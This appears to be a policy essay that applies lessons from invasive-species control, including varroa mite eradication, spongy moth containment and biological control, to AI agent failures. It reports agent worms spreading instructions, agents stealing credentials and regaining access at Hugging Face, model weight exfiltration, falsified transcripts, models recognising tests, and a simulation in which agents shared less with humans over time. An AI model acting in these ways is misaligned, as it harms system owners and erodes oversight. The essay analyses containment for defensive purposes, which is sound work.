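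The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out. The deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. If the Medicare breach had counted as serious, a five-day limit would have removed most of the 29-day wait before the email, but none of the 54 days before that.

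These arrangements rely mainly on large developers to report their own incidents. Residents reported about half of Washington's confirmed hornet sightings, and someone outside the company that made a model might likewise be the first to notice an AI failure. California's office accepts reports from the public, but only about the same narrow class of incidents. An OpenClaw user who finds strange text in an agent's instructions could tell the software's makers, but they may have no way to know whether users of other products have seen it too.

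### Who can isolate the affected systems

OpenAI could stop its own tests and Hugging Face could cut its own network, but neither could act on the other's machines, and the agents had also used accounts at other companies. Queensland's fire ant officers, by contrast, don't need a landowner's consent to act. If an instruction spread through agents with thousands of owners, responders would have to persuade most of those owners to act, possibly within hours.

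Few leading AI companies have published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) attributes this finding to Guidelight AI Standards, which studies these companies' safety practices. Others may have plans they keep private. Having a plan also doesn't guarantee success, since Pluess and colleagues found that eradication campaigns with contingency plans did no better than those without. Publishing a plan would at least let outsiders check afterwards whether the company had followed it.

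Responders need working tools as well as authority. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

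### How to tell that a failure is gone

OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack. Six days later it found and shut down another version that was still running. A company can search its own machines for copies more thoroughly than surveyors can search a forest, but it needs a complete list of what it is running.

Shutting down the agents does not remove what they leave behind, just as killing weeds can leave their seeds in the soil. On 19 July, agents from a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents had stolen the main key six days before.

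Pest managers usually wait two or three generations without a detection before declaring a pest eradicated. For an instruction that spreads every hour, that would be only a few hours. The wait should depend on how long a dormant copy can last, as it does for weeds. Text in an agent's stored instructions could last for months if the owner rarely uses the agent.

Records can also be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found falsified commands or results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all apparently small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different records from the transcripts. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence if the method misses most of what is there. At Hugging Face, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials that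 the company recovered after decoding the attackers' messages.

AI companies mostly judge for themselves whether a failure is over, whereas public agencies declare when a pest has been eradicated. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. METR has called for independent investigations of what caused such incidents and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Either would come too late to contain a failure that doubles every hour, but it could show whether the same failure was likely to return.

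## What can be done when eradication fails?

If an agency can't remove every individual of an invasive species, it can try to keep the species within a boundary, or accept its spread and help people limit the damage. IPBES bases the choice on how far the species has already spread. The agency can also release one of the species' natural enemies, a method called biological control. People would face similar choices if an AI failure had spread too far to remove.

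### Why Australia gave up on eradicating the varroa mite

The varroa mite is a parasite that weakens honeybee colonies until they collapse. Australia was free of it until June 2022, when it turned up in hives that officials kept as an early warning at the port of Newcastle, New South Wales.

The heads of Australia's agriculture departments and of the affected industries decide together whether to pay for an eradication campaign. The National Management Group's *Varroa Mite Response Arrangements* (2024) gives their two tests: eradication must be technically feasible, and its benefits must exceed its costs.

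New South Wales had prepared for the varroa mite for a decade, but its plan assumed that someone would find the mite soon after it came through a port, and it had been there for longer. In the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's webinar *What can we learn from the response to Varroa destructor in Australia* (2025), Chris Anderson, a state official who worked on the response, explained that the plan required teams to search for mites, destroy managed hives and poison wild colonies, but they didn't have enough people to do all of this everywhere at once.

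The number of infested sites rose to about 100 by the end of August 2022 and then hardly changed until January 2023. The teams had been searching less, so the steady count did not show that they had found the edge of the infestation. The state replaced its emergency team with an ordinary programme, which had less access to extra staff. When searches improved in 2023, the number of cases rose month after month.

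Anderson thinks the response relied too much on measures of how efficiently teams were working, which didn't show whether the mite was still escaping. According to the Department of Agriculture's *National Management Group Communiqué* (2023), the group still considered eradication feasible on 27 June 2023 and praised the state's progress. It also raised the spending limit to A$132 million, but gave up on eradication twelve weeks later.

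The NSW Government's *National industries and governments decide to transition varroa mite program* puts the cost at A$101 million and lists three reasons for stopping:

- Some beekeepers had moved hives illegally or skipped compulsory tests.
- New detections showed that the mite was more widespread than officials had thought, and had been present for longer.
- The growing control area had stretched the teams to their limit.

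Support for eradication had also fallen. The Australian Honey Bee Industry Council's *AHBIC Industry Update 46* (2023) reports that the council's member organisations fully supported it at the end of June, were divided in August and mostly wanted to stop by September. The campaign directly affected one in six of the state's registered beekeepers in January 2023 and one in three by September. Teams destroyed more than 30,000 hives, according to The Canberra Times' *Australia stuck with varroa mite after giving up on eradication*.

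In a Department of Agriculture model of hypothetical outbreaks, early eradication was worth A$630 million to A$1.3 billion. At the lower value, spending the remaining A$31 million would have been worthwhile even with a 5% chance of success. But the affected area was still growing, so A$31 million would probably not have been enough. Anderson advises agencies to review whether eradication is feasible as soon as they can't staff a plan as designed, and to have outside experts judge whether the measures are working.

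The replacement plan aimed to slow the mite while beekeepers learned to manage it, and over 70% of its budget went to training and advice. In the department's model, containment reduced losses by 29% for an outbreak starting in Melbourne and 43% for one starting in Cairns.

Management has been difficult too. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Australia has already spent over $100 million dealing with Varroa mite* reports that the mite now lives across much of eastern and southern Australia, and that some mites resist the main synthetic treatments. The Australian Honey Bee Industry Council, which is seeking government support, reports in *Honey Bee Industry Emergency Roundtable* (2026) that the number of registered commercial beekeepers in New South Wales has fallen by 35% since late 2023. Low honey prices and drought may account for part of the fall.

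### A moving barrier against the spongy moth

The spongy moth, whose caterpillars strip the leaves from oaks and many other trees, escaped from an amateur entomologist's yard in Massachusetts in the late 1860s. It now lives in about a third of the American land that could support it. *Slow the Spread* (Coleman and Liebhold, 2023) describes a federal and state programme that has tried since 2000 to slow its spread into the rest.

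Females of the American population can't fly, and young caterpillars drift only short distances on the wind. But people carry eggs much further on vehicles and outdoor goods. New colonies therefore start well ahead of the main population, then grow and merge with it. The programme looks for these colonies in a belt about 100 kilometres wide along the edge of the infested area.

1. Staff set out traps baited with the female's scent, 2 kilometres apart in the half of the belt nearest the moths and 3 kilometres apart in the other half.
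2. Software picks out about 730 suspected colonies a year from the catches. Staff put more traps around some of them to find their edges.
3. Aircraft treat about 150 colonies a year. The treated land makes up less than 1% of the belt.
4. Staff set traps again to check the result.

Most treatments spread an artificial version of the scent so that males can't find females. Very small populations of the moth tend to die out by themselves, which ecologists call an Allee effect, so staff only have to shrink a colony below the size at which it can sustain itself. By the programme's own measure, 91% of these treatments succeeded at least partly, compared with 81% of treatments that kill caterpillars, mostly with a bacterium.

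The moth advanced by an average of 2.6 kilometres a year from 2000 to 2020, down 87% from the historical rate of 19.6. At the old rate it would reach a forest 200 kilometres away in about 10 years, and at the new rate in 77. The rate varied widely by region, however, from an advance of 9.6 kilometres a year in the northern states to a retreat in the central states.

Some of the slowdown would probably have happened anyway. Hot summers have pushed the moth back in coastal Virginia and North Carolina, and the farmland between Illinois and Indiana has few suitable trees. But budget cuts provided a partial test of the programme. Managers narrowed the belt in 2007 and 2008, and the moth then spread faster in the areas they had left out. They restored the full width in 2010.

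The programme cost $238 million from 2000 to 2020, or about $11 million a year, and about half went on finding colonies. In a 2025 analysis, the State of Indiana valued each mile of slowed front at $27,558 and estimated that its planned treatments would cost about $450,000. The treatments would pay for themselves if they slowed about 16 miles of front, not counting the cost of traps. The spending has to continue as long as people want the delay, because the moth can spread faster again when treatment stops.

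### Releasing a natural enemy

Biological control can keep working without yearly treatment, because the pest's natural enemy breeds and spreads by itself. In 1888 officials in California released an Australian ladybird and a parasitic fly, which brought under control the cottony cushion scale, an insect that was damaging citrus trees.

Researchers now normally test what else a pest's natural enemy might attack before anyone releases it. They keep it in quarantine and offer it other species, starting with the pest's closest relatives and including crops and native species at risk. In some tests the enemy has only one species to eat, and in others it can choose between several. The safest candidates can feed and breed only on the pest.

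*Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* reports that people have released more than 2,000 species of natural enemy against about 400 invasive species. These releases brought 226 insects and 57 weeds, or roughly 70% of the targets, under at least partial control. Single releases succeed much less often. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* gives failure rates of 74% for enemies of insects and related pests and 62% for enemies of weeds. Both sets of figures can be correct because agencies often try several enemies against the same pest.

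Recorded harm is rare, with ten negative outcomes among all those releases. *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* reports that a third of the 387 species introduced in Latin America established, and that none of them has a record of harming other species. If a third of all releases worldwide also established, about 1.5% of the established enemies did recorded harm. That is well below the share for alien species in general, probably because researchers choose specialist enemies. The estimate may be too low, since harm to an obscure native insect could easily go unnoticed.

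The cane toad is the best-known failure. In 1935 scientists working for the sugar industry released it in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging the cane. The blog essay *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* recounts that the toads mostly ignored the beetles and spread across northern Australia, poisoning native animals that tried to eat them. Nobody had first tested what the toad would eat, as researchers now do with insects. Such a test would have shown that it eats almost anything, which should have been enough to stop the release, though it would not have revealed the danger to the toad's predators.

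### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once. It can't withdraw an open-weight model this way, because the files are on other people's machines. The developer can delete the original download page and publish a corrected version, but the old files keep working without contacting the developer. People also make altered versions under new names. Changing the licence would affect only users who obey it.

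The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on an open-weight model, so no company could have stopped it by closing an account. A private model would pose the same problem if its weights were stolen.

Once enough people have downloaded a model, eradicating it is no longer technically feasible, however harmful it turns out to be. Responders can still try to eradicate a particular behaviour or make it harder for that behaviour to spread.

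### Patching, closing channels and restricting use

Owners can repair the systems that a failure spreads to, and they don't have to reach all of them. Suppose a repair blocks a share e of the transfers that would otherwise succeed, and R is the reproduction number without repairs. If contacts are random, cases stop growing when the repaired share of systems is above

(1 − 1/R) / e

Zhang and colleagues estimated an initial R of 2.0 to 4.2 for their OpenClaw worm. A repair that worked 90% of the time would have to reach between 56% and 85% of agents to bring R below 1. That would be hard if thousands of owners had to install the repair themselves. An adaptive worm could also find another way in, much as mites have evolved resistance to treatments.

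Closing a channel can work faster, because one registry or website operator can block a harmful file for everyone who uses that service, but it doesn't stop copies that travel another way. Some beekeepers broke the varroa campaign's movement controls even though they were legally binding, so a request to thousands of agent owners would probably get lower compliance.

A barrier like the one against the spongy moth might help at the edge of a company's network. Instead of traps, staff could run decoy agents that do no real work and raise an alarm if their instructions change. If 1% of the agents a worm contacts are decoys, and they are as easy to infect as the others, the worm will make about 100 contacts on average before a decoy raises an alarm. Staff could then isolate the group of agents around that decoy. They would have to treat every group they found, though, because a copied instruction,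 unlike a moth, doesn't need a mate, so a single copy can restart the spread.

Withdrawing a hosted model is the most complete option where it is possible. It would end a behaviour that depends on that model's weights, but not an instruction that other models also follow. The OpenClaw worm, for example, worked with all five models Zhang and colleagues tested. *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* warns that strict limits on hosted models may drive people to open-weight ones with fewer safeguards. The essay gives no figures, but the risk seems real when a free alternative is nearly as good.

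Governments can also restrict where people use a model. In November 2026, US House committee chairs proposed restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive systems.

A similar rule could keep any model with a known fault out of hospitals or power grids. It would protect those systems without affecting copies elsewhere. Operators would need to know which models their suppliers' products contain, including altered versions under other names.

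### The case for defensive agents

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further in *Import AI 467*. He expects the internet to become an ecology of attacking and defending AI agents, so people may need to release their own agents as "white blood cells" against hostile ones.

Clark's argument starts from the worm that Guan and colleagues built, which adapts its attacks and has no central computer to switch off. A defender that could also adapt and act on many machines at once would be better matched to it than a fixed filter. Speed also favours such a defender, because people can't examine each machine in time if cases double every hour. Many machines also have no one looking after them.

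Supporters of defensive AI agents can take some encouragement from biological control. Natural enemies have controlled pests over areas too large for people to treat, and recorded harm is rare. A defensive agent could also have safeguards that an insect can't, such as an expiry date or a list of networks it may not enter.

But the good safety record comes mostly from specialists. An agent that can enter and clean any infected machine would need many of the worm's abilities and could enter uninfected machines too, which makes it more like the toad than the ladybird. An attacker might capture and alter it, and a fault could disable its expiry date. Entering computers without permission would also be illegal in most countries.

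In August 2003 an unknown programmer tried a simple version of this by releasing Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to help. As with the toad, testing only its effect on the target would have missed this harm.

Tests on a closed network could find some of these problems before a release, but ruling out rare problems would take a great many tests. If an agent damaged none of 3,000 varied test machines, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would damage 1,000 machines in a million. The failure rates in biological control suggest that developers would need to try several designs, each with its own risks.

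Clark's comparison with white blood cells better fits a more limited proposal. White blood cells protect only the body that made them, and companies could similarly run defensive agents only on their own networks, where they have permission to act and can switch the agents off. This would leave neglected machines unprotected, which is the strongest remaining argument for a wider release.

Even there, the defender may not have to copy itself. In 2021 a US court allowed the FBI to delete hackers' access tools from hundreds of email servers without asking the owners first. The FBI sent commands to servers it had already identified, so it left behind nothing that could spread. AI agents could do the same kind of work from machines the authorities control, under a court order that names the target and sets an end date.

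## Where does the comparison between organisms and AI systems break down?

Clark's white blood cells are one of several biological comparisons writers have made with AI. *On the Loose*, a newsletter essay written after the attack on Hugging Face, compares swarms of uncontrolled agents to a new species entering an ecosystem. It argues that their arrival is inevitable and that banning all of them would push useful agents into crime. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025), a law article, considers what people who write AI laws could learn from Florida's experience with Burmese pythons.

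### Burmese pythons and abandoned robots

Stone and Stone write about physical machines, such as self-driving taxis, delivery robots and drones, that keep working after their owners abandon or lose control of them. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first pythons in the Everglades, and Florida has nobody to sue for the damage. An abandoned robot could also leave its victims with nobody to sue, and unlike a snake, it might last for a century.

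Most of their proposals would apply before anyone loses control of a machine.

- Licensing: inventors, manufacturers, importers and owners of high-risk machines would need licences, and officials would have to approve each type of machine.
- Tagging: every risky machine would carry a registered tag, and its owner would have to prove regularly that it still obeyed instructions.
- Release offences: letting a dangerous machine loose could be a crime.
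- Bounties: a licence fee paid in advance would go to whoever captured the machine if its owner abandoned it. The fee would be higher for machines that are harder to find.

They also suggest kill switches and parts that wear out, so that a forgotten machine eventually stops.

Since 2017, a Florida state programme has paid selected python hunters an hourly wage, plus $50 for a python longer than four feet, more for each extra foot, and $200 for an active nest. Stone and Stone call the bounties "somewhat effective" but describe the campaign as a losing battle.

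These results weaken the case for bounties more than the case for licences or tags. Florida did not make owners tag or sterilise captive pythons, and nobody had set money aside to remove any that escaped, so its experience does not test those measures. Bounties work against a breeding population only if hunters remove animals faster than the survivors replace them. Stray robots should be easier to remove, since most would not breed and each would have a tag.

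Self-copying software would be much harder to control this way. The state can pay once for a robot because it has only one body, but anyone could make a thousand copies of a model and claim a thousand bounties. A tag would also stop identifying a single machine once it was copied. *On the Loose* proposes lasting identifiers for software agents, tied to a responsible person where there is one, so that companies could refuse to deal with agents known to commit crimes. This might restrain an agent that has to buy its own computing power. It would do little against an instruction worm, because the worm acts through other people's agents, which have genuine identifiers.

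### How five differences affect control

| How AI systems differ from organisms | Screening | Inspection | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some can plan ahead and respond to defenders | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Copies are exact but can change in minutes | Easier until copies change | Easier until copies change | Easier until copies change |
| There is no geographic border | Harder | Easier on channels with an owner, harder elsewhere | Harder |
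| Developers can alter the source | Easier | Little effect | Easier for hosted models only |
| A harmful behaviour may be invisible in its carrier | Harder | Harder | Harder |

Pests adapt to control over generations, but a capable agent can change its tactics within a single run, and some models recognise when they are being tested. *The Next Ecology*, a forum post, suggests that a model that had copied itself to its own server could then experiment on its copies to see which did best, though nobody has observed this. Agents that work together also have to communicate, which can expose them. Investigators could read the messages and reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a kind of written record that invasive species don't leave.

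Exact copying helps defenders. A test of one copy of a model applies to every identical copy, while two seeds from the same weed can differ. A scanner can also find identical files by their digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing one character changes the fingerprint. If a share m of copies changes in each generation, the share that still matches the original after g generations is

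(1 − m)^g

With m at 10%, only 12% still match after 20 generations, which takes less than a day if an instruction spreads every hour.

Changes can also affect what the copies do. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated an economy of 100 farms run by AI agents. Each farm grew hops or barley and had to trade with another to make beer. It then chose how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms closed and new ones replaced them, mostly descended from the farms that had invested most. Each new farm inherited its parent's written principles, which a language model then revised.

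All the farms began with a rule to give humans at least half of their beer. Over 100 rounds, humans received 14% of it, because farms that shared less grew faster. The share rose to 22% when farms started with a second rule, to refuse trade with anyone who wouldn't share, and to 27% when they also required their trading partners to refuse such trade. It was highest, at 33%, when farms relaxed their rules as sharing became rare. Sharing declined over time in all four versions.

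Chassang set high rates of replacement and rewriting to save time, so the speed of the decline doesn't apply to real systems. The simulation also copies whole agents, whereas in the Hugging Face attack it was mainly ideas that spread. But the simulation does give a reason not to rely on a test that found no problems in an agent that can edit its own instructions, since the agent's descendants may follow different ones.

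The lack of a border matters most when removing an AI behaviour that has already spread. Eradication campaigns work best on islands, partly because few new individuals arrive, and the closest equivalent for AI is a closed network. A country that refuses to approve a model also can't rely on a natural barrier to keep it out. Inspection can be more thorough for AI, however, because the operator of a skill registry can scan every file, while port inspectors can open only a small part of the cargo.

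A developer can retrain a model that fails screening and test it again, or replace a model that it hosts, whereas nobody can redesign a weed that is already growing in people's gardens. But the developer cannot replace a model that people have downloaded, and a repair can fail to address the cause of a problem, as OpenAI's repairs to its package store did.

Both organisms and AI models can carry hidden harms, so the difference here is partly one of degree. A plant can carry a disease without symptoms, but a laboratory can still test it for a known disease, whereas no comparable test exists for an unknown trait in a model's weights. The closest equivalent to heat-treating a pallet to kill pests is to train a new model on data from a trusted source, which costs far more.

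### Epidemics, worms, bacteria and insurgents

An epidemic is a better model than an invasion for instructions passed between agents, because an instruction needs an agent to carry it, much as a virus needs a host. The epidemic model accounts for agents that pass on a worm without doing anything harmful themselves, and explains why repairing some agents protects the rest. *Modelling the Threat from AI*, a journal article about self-reproducing machines, recommends containment methods from epidemiology. Public health is less useful as a guide to admitting newcomers, though, because health officials rarely have to weigh an unknown harm against a benefit, as plant assessors do when someone applies to import a garden plant.

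Simple epidemic models also assume that one case is as infectious in a small outbreak as in a large one, at least until susceptible hosts run short. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, explain how collaboration could change this. In their model, a group of N agents tries to obtain computing power for more agents. The average change in the group's size in each round is

N × (κ p(N) − μ)

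where p(N) is the chance that N agents succeed together, κ is the number of agents added per member after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost. The group grows if p(N) is above μ/κ.

Suppose a group of AI agents loses a fifth of its members each round, and each success adds one agent for every two members. The group then needs more than a 40% chance of success to grow. If ten agents succeed 20% of the time, and every tenfold increase in numbers halves the chance of failure, the group reaches 40% at about 26 agents. In a test with ten agents, the group would shrink, while a group of 30 would tend to grow even though no agent had become more capable. This is an Allee effect, like the one that makes small colonies of spongy moths die out.

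Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments, and repeating the tests for each new generation of AI models. They call their own model a toy, and these numbers are only an illustration. The model assumes that a large group loses the same share of its agents as a small one, but large groups may be easier to notice, as OpenAI's agents were when they overloaded the package store.

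Ordinary computer worms are the best guide to models that break into other machines, because their outbreaks left a record of how well patches and off switches work. But an ordinary worm costs almost nothing to run. *On the Loose* points out that a large language model needs a lot of computing power, which someone has to pay for. This limits the spread of copied models, much as food limits an animal population. The limit is weaker when a model runs on stolen accounts, and it barely affects an instruction worm, because the victims pay for the computing power.

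Chassang suggests two further comparisons, one of which is with plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other, sometimes between species. Some plasmids carry resistance to antibiotics. Plasmid transfer resembles the way agents adopt each other's plans more closely than a spreading weed does, because agents don't need a common ancestor to do this.

Doses of antibiotic too weak to stop ordinary bacteria favour resistant ones, and Chassang argues that agents could similarly learn from weak safeguards how to get round them. Training rewarded OpenAI's agents for using improvised channels, which supports this argument. Chassang would therefore regulate experiments that train agents against safeguards, as governments regulate dangerous research on microbes.

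Doctors hold some antibiotics in reserve, and Chassang proposes a similar reserve of models for monitoring and intervention that are more capable than those in wide use. These models would help only if they accepted defenders' requests, which commercial models refused after the Hugging Face attack.

The comparison with bacteria fails when agents plan ahead, so Chassang also compares them to insurgents, who hide in a larger population. Governments fighting insurgents depend on information from civilians. Similarly, developers could train agents to recognise misconduct by other agents, keep evidence of it and report it to people. Chassang quotes one agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because it was unethical. If such agents had also alerted staff, OpenAI might have learned of the attack days earlier. Staff would need a way to check these reports, because a hostile agent could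 send false ones.

Invasion biology deals more directly than any of these alternatives with whether to admit something useful whose effects are unknown, but ecologists disagree about how to make that decision.

### Should a species' origin count against it?

In 2011, Davis and 18 other ecologists argued in *Nature* that conservationists should judge species by their effects and pay much less attention to where they come from. Their main example was tamarisk, a shrub from Eurasia and Africa that Americans began trying to suppress in 1942 because they thought it wasted water. Researchers later found that it uses water at about the same rate as native trees and shrubs, and that an endangered bird prefers to nest in it. Congress still authorised $80 million to control tamarisk between 2005 and 2009. The insect suspected of killing the most trees in North America, by contrast, was a native beetle.

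Simberloff (2011), in *Non-natives*, replied on behalf of 141 scientists that most ecologists oppose only harmful alien species and already recognise that others are useful. The letter's stronger objection is that harm can take decades to appear, as it did with Brazilian peppertree. Calling a new species harmless can therefore lead to bad decisions, and people should watch it carefully if the plants around it have not evolved alongside anything like it.

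Not every ecologist took Simberloff's side. The 2011 blog post *Why I was not one of the 141 scientists who objected* asks whether too many conclusions about invasions come from short studies and from fragile places such as islands.

Davis and colleagues disagree with Simberloff less than their exchange suggests. They support keeping potentially harmful species out, and he agrees that managers should set priorities by impact. They disagree mainly about species that have already arrived and have done no measured harm. Acting on a mistaken belief about a species can do harm, as happened with tamarisk, but so can waiting for proof, as happened with peppertree.

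### Who gains from exaggerating a threat

Haubrock, Parker and colleagues warn in *Conceptual and Ethical Considerations in Invasion Science* that researchers may exaggerate invasions because alarming results attract funding and publication. They say that researchers often call species invasive without evidence, and that studies finding little harm may go unpublished.

The direct evidence is limited. A 2024 review by Pereyra and colleagues found that scientists described introduced species negatively whether or not the species did harm. Simberloff and others objected that the review had looked at the opening sections of papers, where researchers explain why their subject matters. Haubrock and colleagues rely mainly on studies of other fields for evidence about the effect of funding, and accept that invasion science may need its own studies.

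People who write about AI have similar incentives. Joshua Stone, who co-wrote *Python Hunting*, is general counsel to an AI security company, and such companies could gain from stricter rules. Some critics suspect AI developers of exaggerating dangers to get open-weight models banned. Writers can also face pressure not to raise the dangers. *On the Loose* admits that its author avoided the subject of uncontrolled agents for years, partly from fear of being called a doomer. An interest in the outcome is a reason to check someone's evidence, but it doesn't make their warning false.

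### Treating novelty as a warning sign

Keeping Chinese open-weight models out of sensitive American systems, as has been proposed, means judging a model by who made it, which is like judging a species by its origin. Davis and colleagues argue against judging species this way, and their reasoning would favour testing each model instead. Tests can reveal some behaviour but may miss hidden traits, so origin still matters for those.

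Familiar things can become dangerous in new conditions. An interviewee in Scientific American's *A Friend to Aliens* makes this point about native species, citing the mountain pine beetle. Likewise, a familiar AI model becomes a new case when someone gives it more permissions or connects it to many more agents. Rules that apply only to new models would not cover these changes.

Holding back everything new would also restrict too many skills. ClawHub doubled in size between March and mid-July 2026, so at least half of its skills in July were about four months old or newer.

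Ecologists have suggested a way to narrow the list. Lerdau and Wickham, who also replied to Davis, accept that studies of a species' effects can take years. In the meantime, they would give priority to newcomers with four traits:

- The species reproduces quickly.
- It disperses easily.
- Its usual food is closely related to something abundant in the new place.
- Its natural enemies at home are only distantly related to the predators and diseases in the new place.

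In China, the red turpentine beetle breeds quickly, spreads far, feeds on common trees and meets weak defences, and it kills healthy pines. In its native North America, it attacks only weakened trees. Assessors could check an AI behaviour for similar traits by asking how fast it copies itself, how many systems it can reach, whether it works on widely used models and whether existing defences stop it. Nobody has tested how well these questions predict spread.

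Restrictions based on novelty alone should be light and temporary, such as requiring a person to approve outgoing messages for the first few months. They should end unless someone finds evidence of spread or harm. Otherwise, a mistaken suspicion could last for decades, as it did with tamarisk. Monitoring should continue for longer. Haubrock and colleagues describe "sleeper" populations that stay small for years until a change in the environment makes them disruptive, much like a dormant instruction in an unused agent's files.
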